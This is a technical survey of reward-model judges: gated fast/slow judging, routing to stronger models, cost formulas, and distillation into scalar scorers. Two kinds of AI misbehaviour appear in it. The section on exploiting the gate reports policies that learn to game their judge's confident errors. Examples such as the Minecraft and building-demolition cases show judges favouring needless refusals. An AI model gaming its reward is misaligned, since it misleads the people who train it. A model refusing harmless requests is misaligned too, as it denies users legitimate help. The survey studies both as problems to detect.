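The language-model judge produced the best result, by 0.4 and 1.2 points, but the scalar scorer was ahead by 1.6 and 1.0 points when both runs started from the same fine-tuned policy. These gaps are too small to rank the judges with confidence, since a sample of 500 greetings would leave a margin of error of about two points on each figure. The language-model judge had a clearer practical advantage in that it could train the policy without prior fine-tuning, while training with the scalar scorer did not converge without it.

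## Reasoning only on the uncertain cases

A developer can also combine the two kinds of judge. A fast judge gives a verdict on every comparison, and a slow judge reasons only about the ones where the fast judge is uncertain. If c_fast is the cost of a fast verdict, c_slow the cost of reasoning about one case, and p the share of cases passed on, the expected cost per case is

c_fast + p × c_slow.

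In the worked example of an 8B judge, reading the prompt and both answers takes 24 trillion FLOPs and 0.07 seconds. Writing a 1,000-token analysis adds 16 trillion FLOPs and 4.8 seconds. The table shows the effect of writing the analysis in only 30% of cases.

| Unit | Never reasoning | Reasoning on 30% | Always reasoning | Saving against always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOPs per case | 24 | 28.8 | 40 | 28% |
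| Seconds per case, one at a time | 0.07 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 69% |

These figures assume a gate, which lets one model either stop at its quick verdict or go on to reason. The model has already read the input, so it can continue from its stored keys and values. A router sends uncertain cases to a different model, which has to read the input again. If that model also has 8B parameters, each case passed on takes 40 trillion FLOPs instead of 16 trillion, and the saving in FLOPs shrinks from 28% to 10%. Above p = 40%, the router uses more FLOPs than sending every case straight to the slow judge. It still saves time at almost any p, because reading the input is fast.

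Combining a fast judge with a slow one is accurate only if the fast judge's confidence predicts its errors and the slow judge is right where the fast one is wrong. In the next example, a fast judge gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and passes 300 to the slow judge. All three invented outcomes use the same amount of compute.

| Situation | Fast errors among the 300 | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts spoiled | Right out of 1,000 |
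|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 140 | 100 | 20 | 880 |
| Confidence does not predict error | 60 | 43 | 30 | 813 |
| Slow judge repeats most of the errors | 140 | 30 | 20 | 810 |

### A gate on the first token

CAMEL, the 14B judge from Zhu and colleagues, first gives a single-token verdict. The verdict stands if the model's confidence, the absolute difference between log P(A) and log P(B), is at least 5. Otherwise the model writes an analysis and gives a second verdict. A difference of 5 means odds of 148 to 1, so CAMEL skips the analysis only if it gives its first choice a probability of more than 99.3%.

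In one RM-Bench example, a user asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. In its quick verdict, CAMEL chose a refusal over an answer with crafting instructions, but with a confidence of only 0.13, or odds of 1.1 to 1. The gate therefore triggered an analysis, which found the question harmless and changed the verdict.

A judge gains nothing from reconsidering its quick verdict if it always confirms it. To prevent this, the researchers used every training pair twice in reinforcement learning, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B. The reward depended only on the final verdict, so the model had to learn to overturn a wrong first verdict.

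| Measure | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, never reasoning | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Accuracy, gated | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |
| Share of cases passed on | 33% | 41% | 66% | – |
| Fast errors among cases passed on | 19.0% | 37.3% | 42.9% | – |
| Fast errors among cases kept | 3.0% | 12.5% | 22.9% | – |

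The 82.9% reported for CAMEL in the paper's abstract is the score of the version that always reasons. The gated version, which reasons only on uncertain cases, scores 81.1% and gets 70% of the accuracy gain that always reasoning achieves over never reasoning.

The last two rows show that confidence predicts error on all three benchmarks, but it is not a reliable probability. On JudgeBench, CAMEL gives its choice a probability above 99.3% in a third of cases and is wrong in 23% of those. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold from measured results rather than from the probabilities.

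Zhu and colleagues also report results at three thresholds. At a threshold of 5, the accuracies differ by 2 to 3 points from their main results, so these results are useful only for comparing thresholds. The column for tokens per analysis gives the average output divided by the share of cases passed on.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Cases passed on | Average output tokens | Tokens per analysis | Accuracy |
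|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3 | 10% | 105 | 1,020 | 93.5 |
| RewardBench | 5 | 33% | 298 | 910 | 94.2 |
| RewardBench | 7 | 74% | 560 | 750 | 94.3 |
| RM-Bench | 3 | 17% | 219 | 1,310 | 81.3 |
| RM-Bench | 5 | 41% | 505 | 1,220 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 7 | 76% | 784 | 1,030 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 3 | 34% | 610 | 1,770 | 65.6 |
| JudgeBench | 5 | 66% | 1,114 | 1,690 | 67.1 |
| JudgeBench | 7 | 90% | 1,459 | 1,620 | 66.0 |

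Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 improves accuracy by 2.3 points on RM-Bench. It barely improves accuracy on RewardBench, where it nearly doubles the amount of output, and slightly lowers it on JudgeBench.

The analyses are also longest for the least confident cases, so c_slow in the cost formula should be the average cost of the cases that the gate sends on for reasoning, not of all cases. On RewardBench at a threshold of 3, using the last setting's 750 tokens would make the estimate of tokens written about a quarter too low.

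One of the paper's own comparisons weakens the case for the gate. CAMEL's reinforcement learning rewards only the final verdict and leaves the quick one untrained. With reinforcement learning applied directly to its single-token verdict, the same base model scored 83.5% on RM-Bench without writing any reasoning, compared with 81.9% for the gated CAMEL. Its average over the three benchmarks was 79.2%, against 76.8% for CAMEL's quick verdict. It did worse on JudgeBench, with 62.9% against 65.2%. A developer should therefore train the quick verdict as well as possible before adding a gate.

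### Why the savings shrink on hard comparisons

F/S-RM, the judge from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, also starts with a single-token verdict. To make it reason, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to continue with an analysis. The gate uses two measures of confidence:

- Intuition confidence is |P(A) − P(B)|, the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts.
- Token confidence is the average of −log P over the 20 likeliest tokens other than A and B. It is low when the model gives noticeable probability to words that are not verdicts at all.

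The thresholds are the averages of the two measures on training pairs that the model judged correctly. According to the paper's formula, the model reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds. But the paper's results fit a rule under which the model reasons if either measure is below its threshold, because using both measures saves fewer tokens than using either one alone.

| F/S-RM, 8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
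|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Accuracy, gated | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| Cases that stop at the quick verdict | 46% | 36% | 8% |
| Tokens saved | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| Seconds per case, always reasoning | 21.2 | 25.1 | 32.1 |
| Seconds per case, gated | 11.9 | 16.3 | 29.0 |

The gated judge averages 84.3%, practically the same as the 84.2% for always reasoning, and uses 22.5% fewer tokens. It loses far less accuracy than CAMEL's gate, but it also sends more cases to reasoning. The half-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to four verdicts out of 700.

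The formula predicts these times well. A quick verdict takes 0.12 seconds on the A100 used for the test. On RM-Bench the model reasons in 64% of cases, so the formula gives 0.12 + 0.64 × 25.1 = 16.2 seconds. The measured time was 16.3 seconds.

Savings shrink on hard benchmarks mainly because the model is rarely confident there. On JudgeBench, F/S-RM stops early on only 8% of pairs. This rate also varies by task type within a benchmark. On RM-Bench, the 4B version stops early on 83% of safety pairs, 7% of mathematics pairs and 1% of code pairs.

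The skipped analyses may also be shorter than average. F/S-RM skips 36% of the analyses on RM-Bench but saves only 22% of the tokens, which would agree with CAMEL's token counts. However, F/S-RM's time savings are close to the share of analyses it skips, so its evidence is mixed.

A developer who can accept slightly lower accuracy could drop token confidence. With intuition confidence alone, the 8B judge averages 84.1% accuracy and uses 41% fewer tokens. Adding token confidence raises accuracy by about a quarter of a point but reduces the token savings by nearly half.

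### Disagreement between samples

Two probabilities are not enough to measure a model's confidence when its answer is longer than one token. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence by sampling instead. Its system, E-GRM, generates five short answers in parallel and, if at least four agree, accepts that answer. Otherwise, it writes several full analyses and uses a small scalar scorer to pick the best.

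The researchers tested the gate's cost on solving MATH problems rather than on judging answers. The gate skipped reasoning on 58% of the problems. Their text reports 62% less latency and 49% fewer FLOPs than with reasoning on every problem, but their table shows smaller savings:

| 14B model on MATH | Accuracy | Trillion FLOPs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gate | 78.4% | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning on every problem | 75.2% | 23.4 | 3.4 |

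The gate reduces FLOPs by 33% and time by 35%. Removing it raises FLOPs by 49%, which appears to be the same difference expressed relative to the gated version.

Skipping 58% of the analyses saves only a third of the compute because the cost formula also counts the five samples. If the remaining 42% take as much compute as the average analysis, they use 9.8 trillion FLOPs. That leaves 5.9 trillion for the samples, a quarter of what reasoning on every problem would use. The paper reports a sampling overhead of under 5% of the latency of a single generation, which could be right only if hard problems need much longer analyses than the average problem.

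The rule of four in five suits mathematics, where wrong answers usually differ from one another. It is weaker for choosing between two answers, because a judge that picked A or B at random would give at least four matching verdicts out of five 37.5% of the time. Sampling is also unnecessary for single-token verdicts, because the probability of each letter can be read directly from the model's output.

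### Shorter analyses

A developer can reduce c_slow as well as p. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) do both in *StartLux-Decision* with "decision models", which answer questions with a fixed list of options by giving each option a probability. If the most likely option has a probability of at least 0.9, their AutoThink models return the result immediately. Otherwise, they reason for up to 4,096 tokens and return a weighted average of the probabilities from before reasoning (25%) and after it (75%).

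The team tested the 27B version on 7,800 questions that require some calculation, such as applying a company's data-export rules to a particular request. It answered 39% directly, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94. Both conditions for a good gate hold here, but the team designed this test for problems that need several steps, so it favours reasoning more than ordinary chat would.

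A hard limit on length wastes computation if the model often reaches it before finishing its reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to teach the models to finish sooner. A frozen copy of the model computes the probabilities before and after the reasoning, and the reward is how much their quality improves, minus a penalty for excessive length. Training cut the average length of the reasoning by up to 65% and raised the share that finished within the limit by up to 48 percentage points, with little change in accuracy.

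Shortening analyses by 65% saves as many output tokens as sending 65% fewer cases for reasoning, and the two methods can be combined. If a gate sends 61% of cases for reasoning and the analyses are 65% shorter, the model writes about 21% as many tokens (0.61 × 0.35) as it would if it reasoned at full length on every case. Shorter analyses also help on hard benchmarks, where a gate alone saves little.

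### Routing to a stronger model

A gate can only trigger reasoning by the same model. Xu and colleagues instead combine an 8B scorer with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Their scorer reads both answers together and returns one number for the difference between them.

A small difference in scores can mean that the two answers are nearly tied and people would disagree about which is better. But a scorer can also be unreliable because it has seen too little similar training data. A stronger judge can help with unfamiliar material but not with a tie, so the router should send it only the unfamiliar cases. CAMEL's margin between A and B does not distinguish unfamiliar cases from ties.

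To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers replaced the scorer's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. It turns the hidden state for a comparison into a list of features φ and computes

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling factor and Σ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs. The term φᵀΣφ is small if the training data contain many similar comparisons and large if they contain few. The router sends a case to R1 when u exceeds a threshold. This requires no extra model, and the scorer remains about as accurate as one with an ordinary output layer.

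This measurement would be harder with ordinary pointwise scorers, because only the differences between a scorer's own scores matter. Two equally good scorers can give the same answer very different scores, so disagreement between their scores would not show that either was uncertain.

The table gives the results on RM-Bench, where random routing passes on the same number of cases without regard to u.

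| Cases sent to R1 | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Seconds, by uncertainty | Seconds, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 | 518 |
| 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 | 632 | 625 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| all | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 | 5,642 |

Sending only the uncertain cases, 44% of the total, to R1 achieves 69% of the gain from sending all of them, in a little over half the time. It beats random routing by 4.8 points with the same number of calls. R1 takes about 19% longer on the uncertain cases than on randomly chosen ones, so the lead at equal time is smaller, roughly 3.4 points by interpolation. The times also depend on the set-up, because the scorer ran on four local A100s while R1 ran on a remote service limited to 200 requests per minute.

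Most of the improvement is in mathematics, where accuracy rises from 59.5% to 83.5%, and code, where it rises from 54.2% to 78.3%. Safety improves by only 1.5 points. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, the router scores 98.3%, while the scorer and R1 score 95.8% and 95.5% on their own. The router can beat both because each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong.

The scorer was weak, trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs. An 8B scorer from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reaches 92.8% on RM-Bench without a router, which is higher than R1's score. If that scorer replaced the weak one, R1 would have far fewer errors to correct and could overturn more correct judgments.

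### Routing during training

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train a policy from Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. They compared every pair of rollouts and averaged the differences to get each rollout's reward.

| Judge used in training | Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.5 | 22.3 |
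| Scorer only | 0 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Router, by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 |
| Router, at random | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 |

The router adds 1.7 points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Both gains are small, and Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so each score there has a sampling error of about two points. The researchers did not train a policy with R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much of the gain from doing that the router achieves.

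The expected compute per case is also a poor guide to how long a training step has to wait. A group of four rollouts forms six pairs. If 18.3% of pairs went to R1 independently, 70% of groups would contain at least one such pair, and a batch of many groups would almost certainly contain one. A router therefore reduces the number of GPUs needed for judging, but the update still has to wait for the slowest analysis.

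A gate also makes batches smaller, which reduces the time it saves. By the earlier estimates, an H100 takes about 14 seconds to judge 64 comparisons together if the 8B judge reasons on all of them. If a gate selects only 8 for reasoning, processing all 64 inputs still takes about 5 seconds, and writing the 8 analyses takes another 5. Skipping 88% of the analyses therefore saves only about 30% of the time. With hundreds of comparisons waiting, the GPU could fill its batches again and the saving would be larger.

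### A router with a fixed budget

Zhang and colleagues use a different kind of router, RACER, which decides whether a Qwen3 judge should reason before the judge gives any verdict. A small neural network takes an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and both answers, and outputs the probability p of switching reasoning on. Each comparison then needs only one judgment, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_fast + p × c_slow, plus the small cost of the embedding. The disadvantage is that the router has no information about the judge's confidence.

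The developer sets a budget C for the average cost, in multiples of the tokens used without reasoning. Training maximises

accuracy − λ · cost,

and raises λ when the average cost exceeds C. In effect, λ is a price. If it is 0.02 per unit, an analysis that costs 5 extra units is worth writing only when it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 10 percentage points.

A router can go over its budget when the data change. Reasoning is relatively much cheaper on the safety prompts mentioned earlier (3.4 times the tokens) than on the synthetic instructions (11.2 times), so a router tuned on one would misjudge the cost of the other. RACER prepares for this by training on a pessimistic version of its data. It gives each example the following weights, where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost, and a bar marks an average:

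- for accuracy, a weight proportional to e^((r̄ − r)/τ), so that wrong verdicts count for more;
- for cost, a weight proportional to e^((c − c̄)/τ), so that expensive cases count for more.

With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a correct one. A smaller τ makes the router more cautious.

The researchers tested each kind of weighting on OffsetBias, a set of comparisons where reasoning multiplies the tokens by 4.7, with a budget that allowed a multiple of 2. Routers trained on the synthetic instructions, where reasoning uses more tokens, all stayed within the budget, and the accuracy weighting gave the best results. Routers trained on the safety prompts, where reasoning uses fewer tokens, risked exceeding the budget on OffsetBias. The cost weighting kept them within it but was less accurate than the other weightings. A developer has to decide whether exceeding the budget or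 losing accuracy would be worse.

On data like its training data, RACER matched the accuracy of reasoning on every case at about half the cost. The next table compares it with three earlier routers, using averages over three benchmarks with a budget of 4.

| Router | Accuracy, 4B judge | Cost, 4B judge | Accuracy, 8B judge | Cost, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench-KNN | 84.1 | 2.5 | 86.8 | 2.6 |
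| RouteLLM-MF | 84.7 | 3.4 | 88.2 | 4.1 |
| M-IRT | 84.3 | 2.7 | 88.9 | 3.4 |
| RACER | 85.8 | 3.4 | 90.0 | 3.9 |

RACER is the most accurate router, but it uses more compute than two of the others. The fairest comparison is with RouteLLM-MF, which uses about as much compute as RACER and scores 1.1 points lower with the 4B judge and 1.8 points lower with the 8B judge. None of these routers uses the judge's verdict probabilities, so the comparison does not show whether a trained router beats a simple gate like CAMEL's.

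### Errors that both judges make

Routing cannot correct an error that the slow judge also makes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens. They compared each of two decision models that write no analysis, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's 27B Decider, with three language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, 5,003 judgments in all, with human ratings as the standard.

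For each decision model, the researchers collected the 84 errors in which it was most confident, drawn equally from seven sets of texts. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so about 50% of the time. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Another 20 verdicts differed from the Decider's answer but were also wrong, because they placed an essay even further below the human rating. More reasoning effort and more expensive models from the same companies made little difference on Jev's errors.

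Similar figures exist for judges with a fast and a slow mode. CAMEL's developers made the judge reason about cases it had confidently gotten wrong, and the F/S-RM paper counts the fast verdicts that reasoning would have corrected.

| Fast verdicts | Confident errors | Slow verdicts that are also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEL on RewardBench | 61 | 84% |
| CAMEL on RM-Bench | 877 | 56% |
| CAMEL on JudgeBench | 48 | 83% |
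| F/S-RM, 8B, three benchmarks | 214 | 70% |
| Jev, with three other models as slow judges | 84 | at least 96% |
| Decider, with three other models as slow judges | 84 | at least 94% |

One of CAMEL's confident errors concerned a user who wanted to know how to destroy an old building on their own land. The quick verdict favored a refusal over sensible advice about permits and asbestos, with odds of 276 to 1. When CAMEL was forced to reason about the case, its analysis focused on the word "destroy" and reached the same verdict. Reasoning did help with a chemistry problem, where the quick verdict had been wrong with odds of 1,800 to 1. The analysis recalculated a fourth root and found the mistake.

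Errors shared by the fast and slow judges make it safe to save compute by skipping the slow judge when the fast one is confident, because the slow judge would mostly have given the same verdict. But shared errors also limit how accurate the combination can be. It can beat the slow judge only on cases left to the fast judge, where the fast judge is right and the slow judge would have been wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what such combinations would have scored. With Jev as the fast judge and the standard models as slow judges, the best combination beat the best single judge by only 2.0 points, even though they chose its threshold on the test cases. When they chose thresholds on separate cases, the combination did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. It was much more useful for saving money, matching the best language model for less than half the price on seven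 of the nine sets.

Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed with each other. Some of these may be close to the genuine ties that Xu and colleagues want to avoid sending to the slow judge. The study graded single texts against criteria, so the proportions could differ for comparisons between two answers.

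### Whether a policy can exploit the gate

In training, a gate affects which of the fast judge's errors are rewarded. Suppose CAMEL's quick verdict wrongly favors answers with either of two flaws, X and Y. Answers with X win by a margin of 2, which is small enough to trigger reasoning that detects the flaw and rejects them. Answers with Y win by a margin of 6, so the quick verdict stands. Training would then make X rarer and Y more common. As Y spread, CAMEL would also use reasoning on fewer cases, which would look like a gain in efficiency.

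Once most rollouts contained Y, the judge would often compare two answers that both had it. The margin might then be small enough to trigger reasoning, but the judge would still have to pick one of the two flawed answers.

The training runs with gpt-oss-120b as the standard judge show that policies can learn to cause confident errors in the judge that scores them. Most of the policies that exploited a non-reasoning judge reached its top score of 9. Because the rewards were probability-weighted averages, they could approach 9 only if the judge gave nearly all the probability to that score. A gate based on those probabilities would not have sent these verdicts to a slower judge. The runs had no gate, so they do not show how quickly a policy would find such errors when a slow judge catches the others.

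Selecting answers by score has a similar effect even without training. When the 9B verifier of Zhuang and colleagues gave an answer a probability of 80% to 90%, it was right 92% of the time. When the researchers had it pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers, its verdicts in the same range were right only 78% of the time, because choosing the top score favours answers that the verifier overrates. The researchers then corrected the probabilities for this selection, which brought confidence and accuracy to within 2.7 percentage points of each other in all 184 settings they tested. A policy in training keeps changing, so a developer would have to repeat such a correction during the run.

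The policy that Xu and colleagues trained with their router did not get worse on the benchmarks. However, that run made only one pass over its prompts, and final benchmark scores don't show whether the scorer's confident verdicts became less reliable during training. Their measure of unfamiliarity might partly protect against this, since it can flag an unusual answer even when the scorer rates it far above the alternative.

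A developer can look for the problem by sending a small random share of the confident cases to the slow judge too. In the worked example, checking 2% of all cases this way adds about 0.1 seconds to the 1.5-second average. If the two judges disagree more and more often on these cases, the policy is probably exploiting the fast one. The check does not detect errors that both judges make.

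## Distilling a reasoning reward model into a scalar scorer

A gate or router still needs the slow judge throughout training. Distillation moves the slow judge's work to before the run, and a scalar scorer trained on its verdicts then scores every rollout. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts with two or more answers to each, preferably from the policy that is about to be trained.
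2. The reasoning judge analyses each answer or pair and gives a verdict, sometimes several times and with the answers in both orders.
3. The developer discards the analyses and keeps the verdicts, or their average.
4. A scorer with a single-output head learns to predict these verdicts from the prompt and answer alone.

The finished scorer takes as much compute to run as any other scalar scorer of its size. A scalar head does not always remove the compute needed to decode reasoning. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has a scalar head but still writes out its reasoning before scoring.

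### Hard labels, soft labels and score gaps

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers eight times and prefers A six times. A hard label records only that A won. The Bradley-Terry loss then keeps pushing A's score further above B's, however large the difference already is. A soft label keeps the share p = 0.75, and the loss becomes

L = −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A).

This loss is smallest when r_A − r_B = log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1, so the scorer also learns how consistently the judge preferred A. The probabilities a judge gives to the possible verdicts after a single analysis can also serve as a soft label. Averaging, like voting, does not remove mistakes that the judge repeats.

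*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several training targets for a 3B scorer. Models of different families and sizes answered prompts from a set of 10,000 examples, and the teacher was Qwen3-14B, a general language model. In the table, "margin" means that the loss also requires a minimum gap between the two scores.

| Model or training target | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
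|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-14B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 52.1 |
| 3B model before training, prompted as a judge | 57.3 | 69.6 | 34.3 |
| Hard labels | 71.8 | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| Hard labels with a margin | 72.8 | 90.7 | 26.3 |
| Softened labels with a margin | 72.5 | 88.8 | 24.6 |
| RM-Distiller | 80.2 | 87.2 | 34.6 |

With hard labels, the student beat its teacher on the easy comparisons but scored 32 points lower on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The student had evidently learned to reward style more than the teacher does. The answer pairs it trained on are a likely cause, since a stronger model's answer tends to be both more accurate and more polished.

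RM-Distiller changes the pairs as well as the target. The teacher corrects the rejected answer with as few edits as possible, so that the two versions differ in little besides the mistake. It then gives each version a score s, and the student learns to match the gap by minimising

((r_w − r_l) − (s_w − s_l))².

The student also learns to predict the teacher's answers, so that it keeps its general language ability. Because the method combines all three changes, the table doesn't show the effect of the score gaps alone. The pairs clearly matter, though. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same 3B model on the source dataset's own pairs and hard labels, it got 43.2% of the hard comparisons right.

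### Ranked lists in RecGPT-V2

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a distilled judge that learns from ranked groups of outputs. RecGPT-V2 recommends products on Taobao. Its language models predict tags for products a user may want and write a short explanation for each recommendation.

The judge's evaluators each check one quality, such as relevance or diversity, and a "senior reviewer" then grades the output as Superior, Average or Bad. An output with one serious defect is graded Bad. Otherwise, the share or pattern of positive ratings determines whether it is Superior or Average. The team fine-tuned a 32B Qwen3 model for this work. Its decisions on whether an output was Superior matched those of human annotators in 82% of cases for tags and 70% for explanations.

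Three grades are too coarse for reinforcement learning, and the multi-step evaluation is too slow. The team therefore built a scorer by a method it calls Judge-as-a-Reward. The scorer starts from the judge's own weights, with a value head in place of the output layer and a sigmoid that keeps every score f between 0 and 1. Training compares outputs for the same user and situation. Each Superior or Average output y adds the following term to the loss:

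−log( e^f(y) / ( e^f(y) + Σ e^f(y′) ) ).

The sum runs over all outputs y′ with a lower grade. The loss compares a Superior output with every Average and Bad one, and an Average output only with the Bad ones. If there is only one lower-graded output, the term equals the Bradley-Terry loss. Outputs with the same grade are never compared, so the labels provide no ranking among them. All outputs in a group share a context, which the model processes only once.

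| Reward model | Tag hit rate in the top 30 | Explanations that people rated superior |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, RecGPT-V1 | 26.29% | 36.03% |
| RecGPT-V2, scorer trained on single outputs | 31.24% | 37.64% |
| RecGPT-V2, scorer trained on ranked groups | 32.60% | 40.73% |

Training on ranked groups added 1.4 points for tags and 3.1 for explanations. The report's larger figures, relative gains of 24.1% and 13.0%, compare the new system with the old one, so they also include the effects of other improvements. The table doesn't include a policy trained with the full judge, so it doesn't show how much was lost in distillation.

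Starting from the judge's weights preserves what the judge has learned about the task but also fixes the scorer's size. A 32B scorer skips the written analysis and the repeated steps but still needs 32B parameters to read each output. A fresh model can be much smaller, but it has to learn the task from the labels. RecGPT-V2 compares training losses but does not compare starting points.

### How much accuracy a student keeps

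*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares a 27B teacher and a 9B student on the same test of judging computer-generated images. The teacher reasons about an image, then gives a probability to each score on a five-level scale for qualities such as realism. The student learns to output the same probabilities without reasoning first, by minimising the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and its own. Accuracy in the table is agreement with human preferences between two images.

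| Model | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher, reasons | – | 89.6% |
| 9B student of the teacher's probabilities | 1 | 88.6% |
| 9B, reasons, trained by the teacher's method | about 750 | 84.0% |
| 9B, reasons, with the teacher guiding each token | about 750 | 83.1% |
| 9B, trained directly on human scores | 1 | 74.6% |

The student scores only 1 point below its teacher and beats both 9B reasoning models. Training a small model to copy a strong judge's scores worked better here than training one to reason. The student also scores 14 points higher than the model trained on human scores, although both output a single token. The teacher's probabilities may be a better target because they show which neighbouring scores are plausible, whereas a training image usually has only one human score.

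Jin and colleagues then used the student to train an image generator. On 400 prompts, professional annotators preferred its images to the starting generator's by a net 41.3 percentage points. Jin and colleagues did not compare this generator with one trained on the teacher's scores. The result may also not carry over to mathematics or code, where the judge often has to work out a solution before it can evaluate an answer.

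*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) distilled Weaver into a model with about 400 million parameters. Weaver is a committee that makes more than 30 verifier calls per answer and combines them into a probability that the answer is correct. The smaller model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and cut the compute for 100 answers to a question from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ FLOPs), a saving of 97%. The paper's headline saving is 99.97%, which roughly agrees if it covers only verification and the 1.01 exaFLOPs also include generating the answers. The smaller model adds only 0.57% to the compute for generation.

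A student for a narrow task can be even smaller. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a classifier with about 300,000 parameters that detects flawed reasoning. It runs in 5 to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about a hundredth of the time a language-model judge takes, and reaches a macro F1 of 0.86.

Both students were tested on a held-out fifth of the data that supplied their training examples, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar material. This matters because in *RM-Distiller*, the hard-label student outscored its teacher only when the style of the answers matched their quality.

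### What DistilQwen's reward models learn

A distilled scorer can also supply one part of the reward while an answer key determines correctness. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7B reward models on ratings that much larger models had given to written reasoning. One predicts how long-winded the reasoning is (verbosity), and the other predicts how hard it is to follow (cognitive difficulty). The developer sets a target interval for each rating. A rollout rated inside the interval receives no penalty, and outside it the penalty grows with the distance from the interval. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7, a rating of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.2 points before weighting.

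The researchers added these penalties to the usual GRPO rewards for correct answers and formatting, and trained a 7B policy on 10,000 math problems.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.6 | 10.0 |
| Correctness and format | 78.8 | 13.3 |
| With verbosity | 79.0 | 13.3 |
| With difficulty | 80.8 | 16.7 |
| With both | 81.4 | 20.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the difficulty model. The total gain is 13 of the 500 MATH500 problems and two of the 30 AIME problems, so confirming it would require repeated runs. The design limits the harm from a student's errors, because a policy that scores well with both reward models still has to answer correctly to get the full reward.

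### When distillation pays for itself

If a run needs N judgments, the reasoning judge costs N · c_slow. Distillation costs N · c_fast, plus the labelling and the training of the scorer. It is therefore cheaper once

N > (labelling cost + training cost) / (c_slow − c_fast).

The 8B pairwise judge from the earlier example writes 1,000 tokens per judgment and runs in batches of 64 on an H100. It takes 63 GPU-hours to make a million judgments, while an 8B scalar scorer takes 27. Labelling 100,000 pairs with the judge takes 6.3 GPU-hours. Training the scorer on them once takes another 8.1, since it processes 200 million tokens and uses about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Distillation therefore takes 14.4 GPU-hours up front and saves 36 per million judgments, so it reduces total GPU time after 400,000 judgments.

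The table extends this estimate to a smaller scorer and to soft labels that average eight judgments. The last column gives the total for a run of one million judgments, including labelling and training.

| Scorer | Judgments per label | Payback in GPU time | Payback in FLOPs | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, judge only | – | – | – | 63 |
| 8B | 1 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | 41 |
| 8B | 8 | 1.6 million | 5.2 million | 85 |
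| 2B | 1 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 15 |
| 2B | 8 | 930,000 | 1.1 million | 59 |

An 8B scorer saves so few FLOPs per judgment that, over a run of a million judgments, it saves fewer than it took to make. A 2B scorer saves more than it took to make early in the run, provided that it is accurate enough. If each training label is an average of eight judgments, producing the labels uses nearly all the FLOPs that even the 2B scorer saves.

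The judge can always work in large batches because no training step waits for the labels. If the same judge handled one judgment at a time during training, at 4.9 seconds each, the 8B scorer would break even after about 11,000 judgments. Labelling can also be automated further. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a language model uses a few labelled examples to write programs that choose between two answers.

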